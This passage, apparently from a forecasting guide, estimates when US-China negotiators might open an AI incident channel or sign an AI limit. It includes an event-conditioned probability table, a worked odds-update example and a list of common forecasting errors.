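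At the pace of SALT I, negotiators would have to open talks by mid-2027 to sign such a deal by the end of 2029. At the median pace of the four treaties, they would have had to start in 2023. The AI Futures Project calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", though plausible enough to aim for. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". A forecaster should treat 2029 as the date by which the authors think a deal is needed, not as evidence that one will come by then.

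### Events that should move the forecast

All the numbers in the next table are judgment-based estimates. Each one is for an event that concerns the agreement in its column, so naming a negotiator for the incident channel should not change the forecast for a limit.

| Event | Channel open by end of 2028 (now 45%) | Limit signed by end of 2030 (now 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments name a lead negotiator | 50% | 10% |
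| Delegations meet for weeks at a time instead of occasionally | 55% | 15% |
| The two sides have a joint draft text | 60% | 20% |
| The leaders set a date for signing | 55% | 5% |
| A serious AI incident frightens both governments | 60% | 15% |
| A serious AI incident that one government blames on the other | 30% | 3% |
| Talks break down over Taiwan or chips | 30% | 3% |

A forecaster can work out how much an event should change the forecast by comparing how often it precedes success with how often it precedes failure. Suppose a joint draft appears in 80 percent of the negotiations that succeed and 40 percent of those that fail. A joint draft would then double the odds of success. The channel's odds are now 45 to 55, so a draft would raise them to 90 to 55, a probability of about 60 percent. The factor is only two because joint drafts have also preceded failures.

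A signing date helps talks on a channel more than talks on a limit, because a deadline can do little while inspection is unsettled. The first three events tend to happen together, so a forecaster who sees all three within a month should not apply the full change for each.

None of the first four has happened yet, and the next chance is the December summit in Miami. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship. It would be a good sign if the plan named an office and an opening date for the AI channel. Xi also told Trump that Washington should avoid "major setbacks" over Taiwan, so a large arms sale to Taiwan remains the most likely cause of a breakdown.

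All five channel cases took at least six months to reach an agreement, so a lack of news before late March 2027 should barely change the forecast. If there is still no agreement at the end of May 2027, the process will have taken longer than it did in three of the five cases, and the forecast probability of an agreement by the end of 2027 should fall sharply.

### Common errors

- Mixed starting dates. The AI talks and the past cases start from different kinds of event, or the list of cases mixes summits with first sessions. Someone who times the AI channel from the Geneva meeting of May 2024 will find it 31 months old and long overdue.
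- Omitted failures. Every case in the table has an end date, and the success rate is 100 percent or missing. Leaving out the two agreements of 2000 would raise the channel's forecast for the end of 2028 from 46 percent to 61.
- Treating a dialogue as a negotiation. The forecaster gives a first session but cannot name a proposal, a draft or an instruction to negotiate. Taking the New York talks as the first session on limits would raise the chance of a signed limit by the end of 2030 from 3 percent to about 18, before the adjustments for AI.
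- Treating signature as effect. The forecast has one date for "a deal". In August 2025 the Metaculus forecasters put signature and membership of a treaty ten points apart for the same year. For a channel, the equivalent mistake is to stop the clock when leaders announce it.
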